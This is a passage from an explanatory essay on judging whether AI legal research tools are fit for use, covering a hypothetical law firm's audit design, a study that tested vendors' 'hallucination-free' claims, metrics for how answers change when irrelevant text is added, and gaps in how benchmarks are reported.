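$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D = d, B)\,P(D = d \mid B).$$

The review study provides only $P(Z \mid D)$, averaged over the products. The firm can safely use that average if the benchmark score adds no information about how well review will work once the firm knows the state of the draft. Here the score does add information, so the product is a moderator that the firm has to keep in the calculation. Reynolds also warns against counting the same evidence twice, as when two studies share questions, graders or closely related models.

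Studies can agree with each other without adding up to a claim about deployment. Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires designed for people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, as psychologists would expect. But the scores didn't correctly rank the models by their behaviour on related tasks. For sexism and racism, models with higher scores tended to show less of the bias in their behaviour.

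### A hypothetical legal assistant

Reynolds illustrates the audit with a hypothetical group of employment lawyers in Ontario who are considering an AI research product. They would use it to research whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee is likely to be owed. A lawyer would check every memo line by line.

The firm tests the product on 200 past requests of each kind. Before anyone sees the product's work, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo should cite. The product then writes each memo twice, once with its normal search results and once with similar but irrelevant cases added near the top. Graders look for defects before and after the lawyers' review. A memo is defective if a cited source can't be found, a cited passage doesn't support the claim, or a listed authority is missing.

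The firm sets its rule in advance. It will accept a use if the upper 95% bound on the rate of defects after review is below 3% and no citation in the final memos leads nowhere. It will reject the use if the lower bound is above 3% or such a citation remains. Reynolds made up these results:

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Bound on the true rate | Verdict |
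|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

The firm now has evidence for using this version of the product on termination clauses with this review procedure. Before deciding, it still has to weigh confidentiality, its professional duties and the time spent on review. The test doesn't show whether the benchmark score predicts defects, because the firm tested only one product, and that product's score is the same for every request. To find out, the firm would have to run several products on the same requests. It doesn't need to know this for its decision, since the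 test of finished memos replaces the first steps of the chain.

Under this design, a use tested on 200 requests passes only with at most one defect. A product with a true defect rate of 1%, well within the firm's limit, would pass only about 40% of the time. With 400 requests, the same product could have up to six defects and would pass about 89% of the time. A firm that copies this design should test more requests, or expect many good products to end up "unresolved".

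### Products advertised as free of hallucinations

Companies have relied on an untested inference to sell legal products. Several of these products use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer. A Thomson Reuters executive said this reduced hallucinations (false output) "to nearly zero" in one of the company's products, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products in *Hallucination-Free?* and reported that neither company had published evidence for its claim.

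Researchers registered 202 legal questions before running the test and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. OpenAI's GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval apparently reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them.

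In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a California decision about searching cars as good law and cited in support a later case that had overturned it. LexisNexis's promise was therefore true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. The companies had inferred the content of a product's answers from the documents it could search, without testing that inference.

The results refute the claim that these products were free of hallucinations. They don't show how often lawyers get false answers, because Magesh and colleagues wrote or chose the questions and included some to probe known weaknesses, such as questions based on a false premise. The researchers also ran the tests between March and May 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current versions.

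Reynolds uses this study as a real example of products leaving out important authorities, because Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. But that figure doesn't measure silent omissions. Magesh and colleagues called an answer incomplete if the product refused to answer, didn't address the question or cited nothing for its main claims, all of which a lawyer would probably notice. They counted an accurate answer as correct even if it covered only part of the question. Reynolds's own audit is designed to catch mismatches of outcomes like this one.

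### What an average leaves out

An average can also discard information that the next step needs. Suppose evaluators score a model from 0 to 1 on each of $N$ questions, then add some irrelevant text and score it again. If $\delta_i$ is the change on question $i$, the average change and the average size of the changes are

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

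Reynolds describes three models whose average change on 100 questions is zero. The first gives equally good answers both times. The second improves by 0.20 on half of the questions and gets worse by 0.20 on the other half, so its INS is 0.20. The third, like the first, doesn't change, but it does very badly on the same ten questions both times. INS distinguishes the second model from the others, but neither INS nor the average change distinguishes the first from the third. To do that, evaluators have to report how bad the worst results are as well as how much the results change.

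He confirmed this in a simulation in which the worst tenth of questions had an expected loss of 0.80 both with and without the added text. His methods estimated a change of almost zero and a loss of 0.79. The simulation shows that a model can be stable and still fail badly, but it doesn't measure how often real models do.

There is evidence that changes on individual questions cancel out. Reynolds reanalysed 32 comparisons from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median net change was less than 1 percentage point, but the median of the average change per question, ignoring direction, was nearly 7 points. Some of the change per question may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt.

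A law firm also needs separate results for each type of question, because it can't reweight a single average to match its own mix of requests.

### Is this already part of validity theory?

The educational researcher Michael Kane developed an approach in which people validate a particular interpretation or use of a test score, not the test itself. They set out the argument from the score to the conclusion, list its assumptions and look for evidence for each. A critic could say that Kane's approach already covers Reynolds's point, because "the product will receive requests like the benchmark's questions" is another assumption to list.

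Reynolds accepts that a complete argument of Kane's kind would include such assumptions, and says he isn't filling a gap in the theory. Kane compares an argument to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds replies that someone must first check that the links are joined. With AI, developers, academics and customers often produce the evidence separately and someone else assembles it later, so it may have been nobody's job to check that the pieces connect.

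The critic is right that the principle isn't new. The case for the audit is practical and depends on whether people who use it catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. Reynolds hasn't tested this, though he suggests comparing evaluators' decisions with and without the audit.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to machine learning. They identify five inferences and give conditions that would be enough to justify each, although weaker ones may sometimes do:

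| Inference | What it claims | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The score would hold on more data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, drawn independently from one source, and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would hold on other benchmarks for the task | Performance is steady across related problems and data, and informative about other ways of scoring |
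| Conceptualisation | It reflects performance on the task in general | The problem, data and scoring rule represent the task well |
| Predictability | The best score so far is about the best possible | The models are varied, the data are plentiful, and nobody left out important information |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

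Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the scheme to ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures collected in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet can show progress in image classification but can't reliably show how often a model will be wrong elsewhere.

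Their conclusion matters when the chain ends in a decision to deploy. If only the ranking carries over from one step to the next, the firm can work out which model is probably best, but not whether that model makes few enough mistakes to use.

### What developers publish

Many benchmark designers don't provide enough evidence even for the start of such a chain. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks between 2018 and 2024:

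| What the paper included | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% covered something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". The 53.4% figure is generous, because the reviewers also counted designers' arguments that a task was realistic. The exact percentages are uncertain, since two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. But fewer than a third of the papers compared results with a more realistic setting, a comparison that is particularly useful for predicting a product's performance.

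Evaluation cards are an attempt to improve reporting. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) ask developers and other evaluators to disclose what a test is meant to measure, how they checked its validity, how they scored it and whether the model might have seen the questions. They also ask for the settings needed to repeat the test, including, for AI agents, the harness and limits. Nobody has to complete every field. Software collects public information, and the card shows readers what is missing, who reported each score and whether other reports differ.

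When the cards were applied to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from only one party. Scores from different organisations could be compared in 181 cases, and in 94 of those they differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold.

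The typical benchmark had information in only 10.7% of the fields. Designers probably disclose more than that figure suggests, because the software had found detailed documentation for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The figure also counts new fields that nobody had been asked to fill in before. The missing settings are stronger evidence of a problem, since evaluators must have chosen them, or accepted defaults, to run the tests.

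Better cards would help a firm compare scores, but they wouldn't contain any information about its own lawyers or clients.

### Evidence from developers and from users

Some evidence can come only from the developer. The developer knows which version it tested, what data it trained the model on and which changes could make an old result out of date. It also has the model's answer to every test question. If any of this is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent auditor.

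Only the firm can say which requests it receives, how carefully its lawyers check the memos and whether a mistake reaches a client. The firm needs to know when the developer changes the model, and the developer needs to know about failures that its tests missed. Reynolds concludes that if neither side can supply the evidence for a step, the claim that depends on that step should remain conditional.

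The firm can begin with a shadow phase, in which the product writes memos alongside the lawyers' ordinary work but nobody sends them to clients. Once the product is in use, the firm should regularly check a random sample of final memos against a fresh search of the law, because complaints alone would miss the mistakes that nobody notices.

Suppose the firm approves the product for termination clauses and later checks 300 final memos. It finds 15 defects, or 5%, with a lower 95% bound of about 3.1%. Under the firm's rule, the forecast of less than 3% no longer holds.

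If the firm also kept the drafts, it can work out which step failed. In Reynolds's invented trial, 19% of drafts were defective and the lawyers fixed 37 of the 38. If 57 of the 300 new drafts were defective, the defect rate is still 19%, but the lawyers fixed only 42 of the 57, or 74%, so the change is in the review. The lawyers may have become less careful, or the mistakes may have become harder to spot. Buying a better model might not solve either problem.

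OpenAI's researchers did something similar. They compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real use and traced most of their largest errors to the simulated software. In Reynolds's terms, the conditions at the end of the test didn't match those at the start of use.

Checks after release can't replace testing beforehand, because mistakes may harm clients before the checks find them. When the developer releases a new version, the firm can keep its definition of a defect, its grading rules and perhaps its lists of authorities, provided the law hasn't changed. But it needs drafts from the new version and has to test the lawyers' review again, because lawyers who were good at catching the old version's mistakes may miss the new one's.
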